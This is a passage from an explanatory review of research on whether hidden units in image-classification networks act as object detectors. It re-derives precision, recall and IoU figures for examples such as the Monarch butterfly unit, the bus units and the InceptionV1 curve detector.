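The set contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so the 59 among the top 60 are only 5 per cent of them. Activations for Monarchs covered the whole range, from zero to 95, with a mean of 39.2. Seventy-two of the photographs had an activation of exactly zero, although the examples that Gale and colleagues show are easy to recognise as Monarchs. AlexNet also classified all 72 correctly, so it must have used other units to recognise them.

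In 2019 Gale and colleagues added that zero was by far the most common activation for Monarch images. This is weaker evidence against the unit being a detector than it sounds, because exact ties between positive activations are rare after a ReLU. Even a small group of zeros can therefore be the most common value.

The threshold at the top 60 is very strict, so a fair test should also try a lower one. The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, but the paper does not give the recall and false positive rate behind it. The other figures narrow them down. By definition,

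false positive rate = recall − 0.82

The threshold must be above zero, since otherwise every image would pass and informedness would be zero. The 72 Monarchs with no activation therefore fall below it, so recall is at most 1,169 out of 1,241, or 94.2 per cent. The false positive rate is then at most 12.2 per cent, which is about 88,000 of the 720,295 photographs of other things. At these upper limits, 98.7 per cent of the detections are wrong.

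Another figure in the paper gives a lower limit. At the threshold with maximum informedness, at least 96 per cent of the detections were wrong for every unit, which means at least 24 false alarms for each hit. For fc6.1199, this requires a recall of at least 86 per cent and a false positive rate of at least 3.5 per cent. Therefore, 1,060 to 1,170 photographs of butterflies lay above the threshold, along with roughly 25,000 to 88,000 photographs of other things.

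Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of over 99 per cent for this unit. They define the term as the share of non-butterflies above the threshold, which is the false positive rate, but a false positive rate of 99 per cent would limit informedness to 0.01. Their explanation of the figure shows that it is the share of detections that are wrong. Even with that meaning, "over 99 per cent" is slightly too high, because the limit is 98.7 per cent. The same problem affects the unit with the highest informedness (0.91), which is also a Monarch unit. Its false positive rate can be at most about 9 per cent, so at most about 98 per cent of its detections can be wrong. Even with these corrections, both units are poor butterfly detectors.

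If the threshold for fc6.1199 were just above zero, the unit would flag about 17 per cent of all the photographs as Monarchs, and about 99.1 per cent of those would be false alarms. Anyone who took the spike at zero to mean "no butterfly" and the spread of positive values to mean "butterfly" would be wrong about nearly every image in the second group.

### Why a rare class produces so many false alarms

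Powers gives a formula that separates a detector's error rates from the rarity of what it detects:

precision = recall / (recall + c × false positive rate)

where c is the number of images without the pattern for each image with it. For Monarchs, c is 720,295 / 1,241, or about 580. With a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 8 per cent, precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 46.4), or 1.9 per cent. In a set where half the images were Monarchs, c would be 1 and the same unit would have a precision of 92 per cent.

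Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Given one photograph of a Monarch and one of something else, a person could usually tell which was which from the activation of fc6.1199. But someone who used the unit to search ImageNet would find dozens of other photographs for every Monarch. For most detections to be correct at a recall of 90 per cent, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.16 per cent.

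Maximum informedness also tends to favour a low threshold when the class is rare. Lowering the threshold raises informedness whenever recall rises by more percentage points than the false positive rate. For Monarchs, one point of recall is about 12 photographs, while one point of the false positive rate is about 7,200. Judging the unit by its precision at this threshold is therefore a harsh test.

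Gale and colleagues suggest a more moderate standard, under which a detector must have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at a single threshold, so that recall and precision both exceed 50 per cent. Neither threshold for fc6.1199 meets this standard, since the strict one has a recall of 5 per cent and the loose one a precision of at most 4 per cent. The best recall at 50 per cent precision would show whether each unit meets the standard, but none of their scores measures it directly. They do report recall at 95 per cent precision, which was also low.

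### What people saw in synthesised images

Researchers also judge units by images generated to activate them. Gale and colleagues used a second network that generates realistic pictures, and adjusted its input step by step to raise a unit's activation. They made 100 pictures for each unit and showed them in a grid. Each of 333 participants looked at about 50 grids, said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so.

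| Layer | Share of "yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name matched the unit's most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only the units that at least 80 per cent of participants found recognisable. Only about 11 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer qualify, so the 34.1 per cent figure for that layer is very uncertain. Every participant saw an object in the pictures produced from one of these units, and they named it "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

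The output layer serves as a control. People can tell from the pictures what a unit responds to when the answer is a class, so the low figures for hidden units are probably not just a failure of the method. But participants learned in training to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a perfect detector of stripes would have counted as uninterpretable.

### The bus units

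To check whether networks newer than AlexNet have better detectors, Gale and colleagues tested units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors. Those researchers had used Network Dissection, a method that compares a unit's feature map with hand-labelled regions of images. Some of the networks were trained on ImageNet and others on Places-365, a collection of scenes. The test set had 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, including the three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus).

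The study focuses on the unit with the highest Network Dissection score in each of three networks:

| Network and training set | Mean for buses | Mean for other images | Buses among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| VGG-16, Places-365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |

All three units respond more to buses than to other images on average, but Gale and colleagues conclude that none is selective enough to be a bus detector. The unit from the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet is like unit D in the lemon example, because its mean activation is high for buses but no buses are among its top images. The VGG-16 unit is much better. Its top 100 images include 53 buses, about 180 times the 0.3 expected by chance, but that is only 18 per cent of the 300 buses.

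Choosing units by their Network Dissection score did not always find the most selective ones. Another unit in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had 58 buses among its top 100 images. That was the highest count for any of the 49 bus units in the three networks, so choosing more selective units would not have changed the conclusion much.

The labels probably make the results look somewhat worse than they are, because a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if a bus fills half of it. Nobody in this study counted how many false alarms contained buses.

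### A class is not a pattern

The main reply to Gale and colleagues is that the feature a hidden unit detects need not correspond to a class. Suppose fc6.1199 detects a texture of dark lines on orange. A Monarch with open wings has this texture, but another butterfly or a piece of cloth might have it too. A response to the cloth would correctly detect the texture but would count as a false alarm under the class labels.

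*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that responds to only the dogs and the cat is a perfect pet detector. As a dog detector, it has a precision of 67 per cent, because the cat is a false alarm. As an animal detector, it has perfect precision but misses half the animals.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the effect can be much larger. A unit might, for example, respond to every dog and to nothing else. If 100 of the classes are dog breeds and all classes are equally common, this unit has a recall of 100 per cent as a Labrador detector and a false positive rate of 99/999, or 9.9 per cent. Its informedness is 0.90, yet 99 per cent of its detections are wrong. AlexNet's best unit had nearly the same figures for Monarchs. These figures are consistent with both a poor detector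 of one class and a perfect detector of something that many classes share.

There is evidence that units respond to such broader categories. In the last convolutional layer of their ImageNet network, Zhou and colleagues found that 15 of the 256 units detected dogs. They also found units that detected categories narrower than an object's name, such as six units in the scene network that each detected a particular type of lamp. Such a unit would miss most lamps even if it detected its own type without error.

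The choice of names may also explain much of the difference between the two studies' precision scores. Zhou and colleagues let workers give answers such as "blue" or "vertical lines", and about 60 per cent of units exceeded 75 per cent precision. Gale and colleagues accepted only ImageNet classes in 2019, and average precision in the last convolutional layer was 9.6 per cent. Free naming also makes the test easier because the workers chose a name after seeing the images it had to fit. Nobody checked whether the unit responded to other images that the name described.

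*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) assigns each unit a set of classes, based on the labels of its most activating images and weighted by their activations. A unit that responds to dogs would get a list of breeds instead of a low score for one of them. The method considers only the most activating images and only patterns that a list of classes can describe.

Gale and colleagues accept part of the reply. They write that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes, and that such features are "weakly correlated" with the class. The figures derived above also give a weak correlation. According to Powers, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the square root of informedness times markedness, where markedness is here the share of detections that are Monarchs minus the share of non-detections that are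 Monarchs. For fc6.1199, the result is between 0.10 and 0.18. It is low mainly because Monarchs are so rare. A Monarch is still about 8 to 24 times as likely as an image from another class to lie above the threshold.

### Which conclusions survive the reply

The criticism of the scores still holds, whatever fc6.1199 detects. A unit can have high precision among 60 images and still miss 95 per cent of a class, and a unit with high class selectivity for one class can score equally high for another.

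Oikarinen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different test. They took good descriptions of units and made them worse, either by randomly removing half of the images that counted as examples or by adding random wrong ones until there were about twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The share of top images that fit the description, which they call recall, never fell when they added wrong examples. The difference between the two means often failed to fall when they removed correct examples. Both versions of balanced accuracy they tested also failed, and maximum informedness is a rescaled version of one of them. The main cause was again that most patterns are rare.

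One score that passed both tests is F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

As a Monarch butterfly detector, fc6.1199 has an F1 of 0.09 at the top-60 threshold and between 0.03 and 0.08 at the threshold that maximizes informedness. The name "Monarch butterfly detector" therefore describes the unit poorly at both thresholds, even if the unit detects some other pattern perfectly.

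The finding that none of the sampled AlexNet units is localist for a class also holds, though most of the network's output units would fail the same test if it were applied to their activations before the softmax. The broader conclusion that these networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers does not follow from the AlexNet scores, because Gale and colleagues scored those units only against single classes, and some objects, such as "dog", are broader than a class. The bus units are better evidence for that conclusion because "bus" combines three classes into an ordinary object, but they cover only one object.

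The reply does not show that fc6.1199 reliably detects a wing texture, or anything else. If the unit does reliably detect a wing texture, the texture should be visible in nearly all of the 25,000 to 88,000 other photographs above the threshold and missing from nearly all of the 72 Monarchs with an activation of zero. A researcher could check this by mixing a random sample of those other photographs with the 72 Monarchs and asking people who don't know the activations which photographs contain the texture.

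## Matching units to objects, parts, shapes and textures

To find out whether a unit detects a wing texture or a wheel, a researcher needs images with labels for textures and wheels. Network Dissection, the method behind the bus labels, uses a dataset made for this purpose, called Broden. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (*Network Dissection*, 2017) built it by merging five labelled collections. It has labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures, 11 colours and 468 scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so one pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black", but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image.

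Broden has no labels for shapes, so a unit that detects circles can match only a labeled concept that tends to be round. One unit that people described as detecting horizontal lines got the label "crosswalk".

### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

Network Dissection scores each convolutional unit in five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
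2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and set a threshold that 0.5 per cent of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold.
4. For each label, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

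Suppose the dataset had only a million pixels, 8,000 of them showing wheels. For one unit, the threshold marks 5,000 pixels, of which 2,000 show wheels. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000 / 11,000, or 0.18. The unit counts as a wheel detector, even though it misses three quarters of the wheel pixels and three fifths of the pixels it marks show something else.

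The cut-off is much lower than that. With an overlap of 500 pixels, the IoU is 500 / 12,500, or 0.04, so a unit can pass when almost nine tenths of its marked pixels lie outside wheels. This is still far better than chance, since 5,000 pixels marked at random would include about 40 wheel pixels. The best units score much higher. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports bus and aeroplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25. If the marked and labelled areas are equally large, an IoU of 0.25 means that 40 per cent of each lies inside the other.

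The low cut-off helps to explain how a unit can count as a bus detector under Network Dissection but fail the tests that Gale and colleagues applied. The same formula can be applied to whole images. At its top-60 threshold, the Monarch butterfly unit had 59 hits, 1 false alarm and 1,182 misses. Its score is therefore 59 / 1,242, or 0.048, which is high enough for it to count as a Monarch detector.

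The cut-off is also much harder to reach for common patterns. Every Broden pixel has one of the eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 91,000 pixels in a million. Even if all 5,000 marked pixels had that colour, the IoU would be only 0.055. A unit passes only if at least about 74 per cent of its marked pixels have the colour, compared with 10 per cent for the wheels. No unit can pass for a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels. For other categories, the calculation includes only images with at least one label from that category, so the limits vary.

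IoU has some support as a way of comparing names. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it was one of five measures, out of 18, that passed both of their tests with worsened descriptions. For the pet detector in their example, the IoU is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". But the method can choose "pet" only if the dataset has that label.

### A threshold that always creates two states

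Because the threshold is a fixed quantile, every unit is "on" at 0.5 per cent of positions, whatever the shape of its activation distribution. If activations follow N(0, 1), which has one peak, the threshold is 2.58 and lies in the distribution's smooth upper tail.

The threshold can also miss a real gap. In an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), the valley is at 2 but the threshold is at about 6.3, so about 99 per cent of the upper mode counts as "off". The threshold would fall between two modes only if the upper one held about 0.5 per cent of positions, and at that share this mixture has no second mode. A match with a Broden label is therefore evidence for the third premise, that a nameable pattern separates high activations from low ones, but not for the first.

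### Which patterns the units matched

The most detailed counts are for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. These counts are based on human descriptions rather than IoU scores. Workers described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other raters checked the descriptions. The table counts the units whose descriptions passed, and its last column shows how often raters accepted Network Dissection's own labels for these units.

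| Convolutional layer | Units described | Objects | Parts | Materials | Textures | Colours | Scenes | Method's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 36 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 53 | 45 | 4 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 109 | 13 | 2 | 64 | 44 | 15 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 127 | 17 | 9 | 72 | 19 | 14 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 114 | 16 | 8 | 23 | 12 | 21 | 71% |

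Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels, which covers about 138 of the layer's 256 units. They accepted 91 per cent of the labels that people had written. The method did worst on textures, where raters accepted 39 per cent of its labels and 96 per cent of those written by people. Raters saw only the 15 images that activated each unit most strongly, so these percentages do not measure how often a unit fails to respond to its pattern.

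Zhou, Bau and colleagues also compared other networks by how many different labels the units in the last convolutional layer matched. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on ImageNet. VGG matched the most labels relative to its number of units. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of them, which learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors.

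With so many labels and such a low cut-off, some matches could be accidental. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the fifth layer's activations, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, so a network that reverses it classifies exactly as before. But the number of different labels matched fell by 80 per cent. Most of the matches therefore depend on the individual units that training produced. The remaining fifth gives a rough idea of how many labels arbitrary mixtures can match.

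The label a unit matches may not describe what it detects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes and found that 117 of the 256 units in its fifth layer changed labels. In 47 of these the old and new patterns had similar shapes, in 31 similar textures, and in 18 similar colours. One unit went from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls. Retraining may have changed what this unit detects, or the unit may have responded to something white and streaky all along. The method also keeps only the best label for each unit, so it doesn't show which units are polysemantic, such as one in GoogLeNet that responded to white ellipsoids and jets.

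### Testing names on new images

Network Dissection chooses the best of more than a thousand labels for each unit and scores it on the same images, so luck can raise the score. Testing the label on new images is fairer. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) did this for a ResNet that sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "bathroom", "street" and "skyscraper". The paper studied the 64 units of a fully connected layer near the output, 50 of which were active for at least one image.

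For each unit, the researchers collected the photographs that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20 per cent. Unit 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so its two groups had activations of at least 8.72 and at most 2.18. A program then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for one that fitted the objects in the first group but not those in the second. For unit 1 it chose "cross_walk". This procedure leaves out every photograph between the two limits, so it produces two separate groups even when the distribution has no gap.

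The researchers tested each name by searching for it on Google Images. They confirmed a name if at least 80 per cent of the resulting images activated the unit, regardless of how many other images also activated it. Twenty of the 50 names passed. The researchers kept a fifth of the images for a second test, which 19 of the 20 names passed.

They describe an image as activating a unit if it reached 80 per cent of the unit's maximum, but their figures do not fit this definition. In the second test, 91.5 per cent of the crosswalk images activated unit 1. If all of these had exceeded the 80 per cent threshold of 8.72, the mean for crosswalk images would have been at least 7.98, but it was 4.17. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) gives the same percentages for several units as the share of images with activation above zero. The 2023 figures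 are almost certainly shares of the same kind, based on a much weaker standard than 80 per cent of the maximum.

### Crosswalks and buildings

The confirmed names include some that fit far better than others:

| | Unit 1, "cross_walk" | Unit 0, "building" |
|---|---|---|
| First test: images with the name that activated the unit | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| First test: other images that activated it | 28.9% | 72.3% |
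| Second test: mean activation, named and other images | 4.17 and 0.67 | 2.08 and 1.81 |
| Second test: median activation, named and other images | 4.13 and 0.00 | 2.00 and 1.50 |
| Mann-Whitney z-score | −8.92 | −1.28 |
| p-value | below 0.00001 | 0.0995 |

Both names passed the first test with nearly the same score. But unit 0 was active for almost three quarters of the images from other search terms, so its activity is only weak evidence that an image shows a building. Those terms included "skyscraper" and "road", whose images often contain buildings, so the actual false positive rate is probably lower.

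The second test was the Mann-Whitney test. It ranks all the images by activation and checks whether images with the name rank higher than a random selection would. For unit 1, it compared 47 crosswalk images with 666 others. The z-score can be converted into a more useful number, the probability that a random image with the name activates the unit more than a random other image does:

P = 0.5 + |z| × √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

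where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. Without a correction for ties, P is about 0.89 for crosswalks and 0.56 for buildings, where 0.5 would be chance.

For a given P, the z-score grows with the square root of the number of images. With ten times as many images and the same overlap, the z-score for buildings would be about −4.05 and the p-value about 0.00003, but the unit would be no better at detecting buildings. A tiny p-value shows that the two groups differ, but not that they are far apart. Among the names that passed, "lid, soap_dispenser" had a p-value below 0.00001. All 33 images with that name activated its unit, but so did 80 per cent of the other images.

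Dalal and colleagues later measured false positive rates at higher thresholds. For unit 1, the rate among Google images fell from 28 per cent at a threshold of zero to 1.5 per cent at a threshold of 40 per cent of the maximum activation. The unit is a fairly precise crosswalk detector at the higher threshold. But if the maximum was still 10.90, that threshold is 4.36, which is above the median activation of 4.13 for crosswalk images, so the unit would miss slightly more than half of them.

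They then repeated the measurement on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the source of the network's training images, after paying people to fill in missing labels. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the false positive rate for crosswalks was 9.8 per cent, more than six times the rate for Google images. They had already noticed that images of roads, cars and fire hydrants without crosswalks also activated the unit, and suggested that it might respond to other parts of a street. If so, a collection with more street scenes would produce more false positives.

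Dalal and colleagues call these rates "error margins" and interpret them as the chance that a detection is wrong. One unit, labelled "buffet", exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum for 12.4 per cent of images without buffets, and they conclude that at most about 12.4 per cent of its detections are wrong. But the share of wrong detections also depends on how rare buffets are. If 10 of 1,000 photographs showed buffets, the unit would detect at most 8 or 9 of them and produce about 122 false alarms, so at least 93 per cent of its detections would be wrong.

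Combining units lowered the rate considerably. For the label "skyscraper", unit 22 was active for 99 per cent of skyscraper images and 55 per cent of others. Units 22, 26, 54 and 63 were active together for 81 per cent of skyscraper images and 13 per cent of others. This resembles the coarse coding in the family-tree network.

### Names that failed

Thirty of the 50 names failed the first test. None of the images for "paper_towels, jar" activated the corresponding unit, and only 6 per cent of fire hydrant images activated theirs. For 11 of the 30, images with the name activated the unit less often than other images did.

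The program had given all of these names a "coverage" above 0.96 on the original photographs. Coverage is the share of photographs that a name sorts correctly into the strong and weak groups, and high coverage is easy to achieve when the strong group is small. If 10 photographs activate a unit strongly and 990 weakly, a name that fits none of the 1,000 still sorts the 990 correctly and has a coverage of 0.99.

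The 80 per cent rule also rejected at least one name that was better than some it accepted. "Fire_escape" failed because only 61 per cent of its images activated unit 23. However, only 18 per cent of other images did, a difference of 43 percentage points. The difference for "building", which passed, was 17 points.

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) tests two other ways of naming the same units. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose among 20,000 common English words, produced 8 names that passed the first test, and all 8 passed the second. GPT-4, a language model that saw only lists of the objects in each photograph, produced 27 names that passed the first test, and 25 of them also passed the second. The researchers still prefer their own method because it produced more distinct names (19, compared with 12 for GPT-4).

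Of the 27 GPT-4 names that passed the first test, 22 matched or slightly reworded one of the network's ten output classes, such as "Bathroom", "Living Room" and "Street Scene". Units this close to the output may largely follow the classes the network learned to tell apart. GPT-4 called unit 1 "Street Scene", and 92 per cent of the images with that name activated it, compared with 30 per cent of others. For "Cross_walk", the figures were 89 and 29 per cent. These tests cannot show which name is right. Photographs of streets without crosswalks and close-ups of painted stripes with no street in view would help distinguish them.

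The false positive rate also depends heavily on which non-matching images are used in the test. CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 both named unit 49 "bedroom", and in each test about 96 per cent of bedroom images activated it. However, 56 per cent of images for the other CLIP-Dissect names also activated it, compared with 36 per cent of images for the other GPT-4 names.

### Generating images from a description

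Recent methods test a description by generating images from it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first keeps only units whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median activation. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 images with the highest activations, crops each to the area that activated the unit most, and groups the crops, since one unit may respond to several patterns. CLIP then chooses the descriptions that best fit each group.

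To test a description, they give it to a text-to-image model and measure how many of the generated pictures activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the method had proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26 per cent of the beard pictures activated the unit that strongly, compared with 98 per cent of the coat pictures, so the beard description was probably wrong.

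For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average was 86 per cent with this method, 58 per cent with CLIP-Dissect and 45 per cent with Network Dissection. However, Ji and colleagues recalculate the average after discarding every description that scores below the initial one. If four descriptions scored 20, 40, 80 and 100 per cent, this would raise the average from 60 to 90 without improving any of them. Without the verification step, their average was 73 per cent, still higher than for the older methods. They do not report how many descriptions they discarded. If removing weak descriptions accounts for the whole rise from 73 to 86 per cent, they must have removed at least 16 per cent of them.

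The score also ignores non-matching images that activate the unit, so "dog" could score 100 per cent for the pet detector even though the label is too narrow. This is why the share of matching images that activate a unit is not among the five measures that passed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

The first step selects for long tails rather than two modes. Suppose the humps of the invented wheel unit, at 1 and 7, were equally large and each had a standard deviation of 1. The median would be 4 and the 99th percentile about 9, a ratio of 2.3, so the method would drop the unit. A single-peaked distribution with a long enough tail would pass. Changing the required ratio from 4 to 12 barely affected the results.

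*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a similar study of monkeys, includes a control that Ji and colleagues do not report. It describes neurons in V1 and V4, two areas of the visual cortex, in words and tests the descriptions with generated images. For 96 per cent of V4 neurons, the best generated image produced a response above the neuron's 95th percentile. Unrelated images, adjusted in position and size in the same way, did so for only 9 per cent. The difference must therefore come from the content of the descriptions.

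The researchers also described what lowers each neuron's response. Among the V4 neurons that were not usually nearly silent, images generated from these descriptions pushed 98 per cent of neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses, compared with 13 per cent for unrelated images. A low response in these neurons can therefore indicate the presence of a particular kind of content, as well as the absence of the preferred kind.

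## A curve detector whose activations have a single peak

If the activations of every pattern detector had two modes, a single peak would be enough to show that a unit is not a pattern detector. The best way to test whether they all do is to look at a unit that researchers already understand well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes curve detectors as probably the best-characterised neurons in that network. Much of the work on them concerns unit 379 in the layer mixed3b (3b:379), one of ten units in the layer that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, who wrote *Curve Circuits* (2021), noticed this family of units in 2018 and published a detailed study of it in 2020, after months of work that they had expected to take a week.

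### The shape of the distribution

The researchers plotted the unit's pre-activations for the ImageNet photographs. The mean was about −200 and only 11 per cent of the values were positive, so ReLU turns the other 89 per cent into zeros. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the positive part of the density is roughly a straight line sloping downwards, which means that it follows an exponential distribution:

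f(x) = (0.11 / m) × exp(−x / m)

where m is the mean of the positive activations. This density falls all the way from zero, so it has no second peak. It also has no shoulder of the kind that the earlier mixture of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) produced when only 1 per cent of images had the pattern. About 5 per cent of the positive activations are above 3m, 0.7 per cent are above 5m, and almost none are above 10m.

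Plotting this unit's activations on a log scale could still produce two peaks. If m is 100, a plot of log(x + 1) has one peak at 0, from the zeros, and another around 4.6, from the positive activations. A reader could easily mistake these for "no curve" and "curve".

### Evidence that the unit responds to curves

When the researchers generated images to activate 3b:379 as strongly as possible, they always got curves, even when they also optimized for variety. They then looked at photographs from the whole range of pre-activations. Those with the highest values contained curves like the generated ones. Those with weakly positive values contained imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs.

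One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand into four categories, without seeing the activations. The categories were curves close to the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and "opposing" curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The categories separated cleanly by activation. The sample had a fixed number of images from each range of 100 activation units, so strong activations were far more common in it than in ImageNet.

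Many images activated the unit even though the labeller had seen no curve in them. To find out why, the researchers calculated exactly what each unit in the previous layer contributed by multiplying its activation by its weight. They then visualized these contributions and found faint curves that the labeller had missed. By then the labeller had looked at so many curves that afterimages made it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion. Clocks were also common among the most activating photographs, and the same method indicated that the unit was responding to their curved outlines.

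The pictures are weaker evidence about the apparent false alarms. The lower units with the largest weights include detectors for smaller curves that together make up the preferred arc, so a picture of their contributions will probably resemble an arc for almost any image that activates 3b:379. A fairer check would be to mix the apparent false alarms with images that don't activate the unit, and ask several people who don't know the activations to mark any curves they see.

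Drawings avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows what is in them. Simple drawn curves raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The response depended strongly on the curve's orientation, much less on its radius, and little on colour or brightness. Straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, produced a partial response at the right orientation.

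The researchers also drew angles to test whether the unit would respond to any shape with the right orientation. It responded when one arm of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The strongest response rose each time they rounded the corner further. But some barely visible changes to a drawn curve shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so even a close match to the preferred curve does not guarantee a high activation.

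Two further results make a coincidence unlikely. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to detect curves, and its units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, a very different kind of network. Each detector is tuned to one angle, and together they cover the full circle.

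### Causality, generality and purity

"This unit detects curves" can mean several things, and the researchers defend three of them separately. One is causality, which means that the curve itself activates the unit, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. The drawings are strong evidence for this, because an arc on a plain background has no clock face or wheel around it. Causality here covers only the image's effect on the unit, not the fourth premise, that the network uses the unit's output in classifying.

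Generality means many kinds of curve activate the unit. The evidence of this is good for the properties the researchers varied, such as radius and colour, although the unit's sensitivity to tiny changes limits its generality somewhat.

A unit is pure if it has no second, unrelated function, or in other words is not polysemantic. Purity is the hardest of the three to establish, because generated images show only what activates the unit most, and a sample of photographs can miss a rare second pattern. The researchers therefore conclude only that any second function would have to be rare.

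How pure a neuron seems can also depend on how we describe what it detects. Unit 4a:406, in the next layer, looked like a detector of upward curves that also responded, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. It looks reasonably pure as a detector of tilted circles, even though it looks impure as a curve detector.

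### Curves that leave the unit weak or silent

The researchers themselves raised a serious difficulty. When they weighted the hand-labelled images by how common each activation is in ImageNet, most of the images labelled as curves were ones that activated the unit weakly or not at all. They therefore did not publish a precision-recall curve, which shows precision and recall at every threshold, arguing that labelling errors among the many weak and silent cases would dominate the recall figures.

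An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose there are 10,000 positions in photographs, with these activations and labels:

| Activation | Positions | Labelled as curves | Total activation | Part of it from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,900 | 178 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 300 | 90 | 72 | 27,000 | 21,600 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 360 | 87,000 | 36,600 |

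At a threshold of 200, precision is 82 per cent but recall is only 23 per cent, because only 82 of the 360 curves lie above the threshold. Only 2 per cent of the silent positions are labelled "curve". If all of those labels were mistakes, recall would be 45 per cent. If they were correct and the labeller had missed an equal number of curves among the silent positions, recall would be 15 per cent. Small labelling errors in the silent positions, which are the largest group, can therefore change recall by a factor of three.

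As an alternative, the researchers measured each activation level's contribution to the unit's expected value, or mean activation. The contribution of an activation x is

x × p(x)

where p(x) is its probability. In the example, curves make up 17 per cent of the positions where the unit is active, but they supply 36,600 of the 87,000 units of activation, or 42 per cent. For the real unit, curves and imperfect curves together supplied 55 per cent. The reason for weighting by activation is that the next layer multiplies the unit's output by a weight, so a larger output has a larger effect. Max pooling favours high activations even more.

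This does answer the worry that strong activations are too rare to matter. For an exponential distribution, the share of the expected value that comes from activations above t is

(1 + t / m) × exp(−t / m)

Activations above 3m therefore supply 20 per cent of the expected value, although they occur at only about 0.5 per cent of all positions.

Contribution to expected value behaves like precision with extra weight on strong activations, and it does not measure recall, the share of curves that the unit detects. A position where the unit is silent contributes nothing, so the figure in the example stays at 42 per cent whether the silent positions contain no curves or several hundred. The researchers attribute the other 45 per cent of the real unit's expected value to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. This is plausible, but nobody has relabelled those images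 blind.

Recall would be easier to measure by starting from the curves. People could mark every curve near the unit's preferred orientation in a random set of photographs, and a researcher could then look up the unit's activation at each mark. Until someone does this, 3b:379 is a counterexample if a detector only has to be activated by curves and reliably indicate them when its activation is high, but it is open to doubt if a detector must also find most of the curves in photographs.

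### One peak on photographs, two on drawings

The single peak has at least two likely causes. Clear curves at any one orientation are rare in photographs, and imperfect curves fill the range between no response and a strong one. Both causes depend partly on the images, so a different set of images could give the same unit two peaks.

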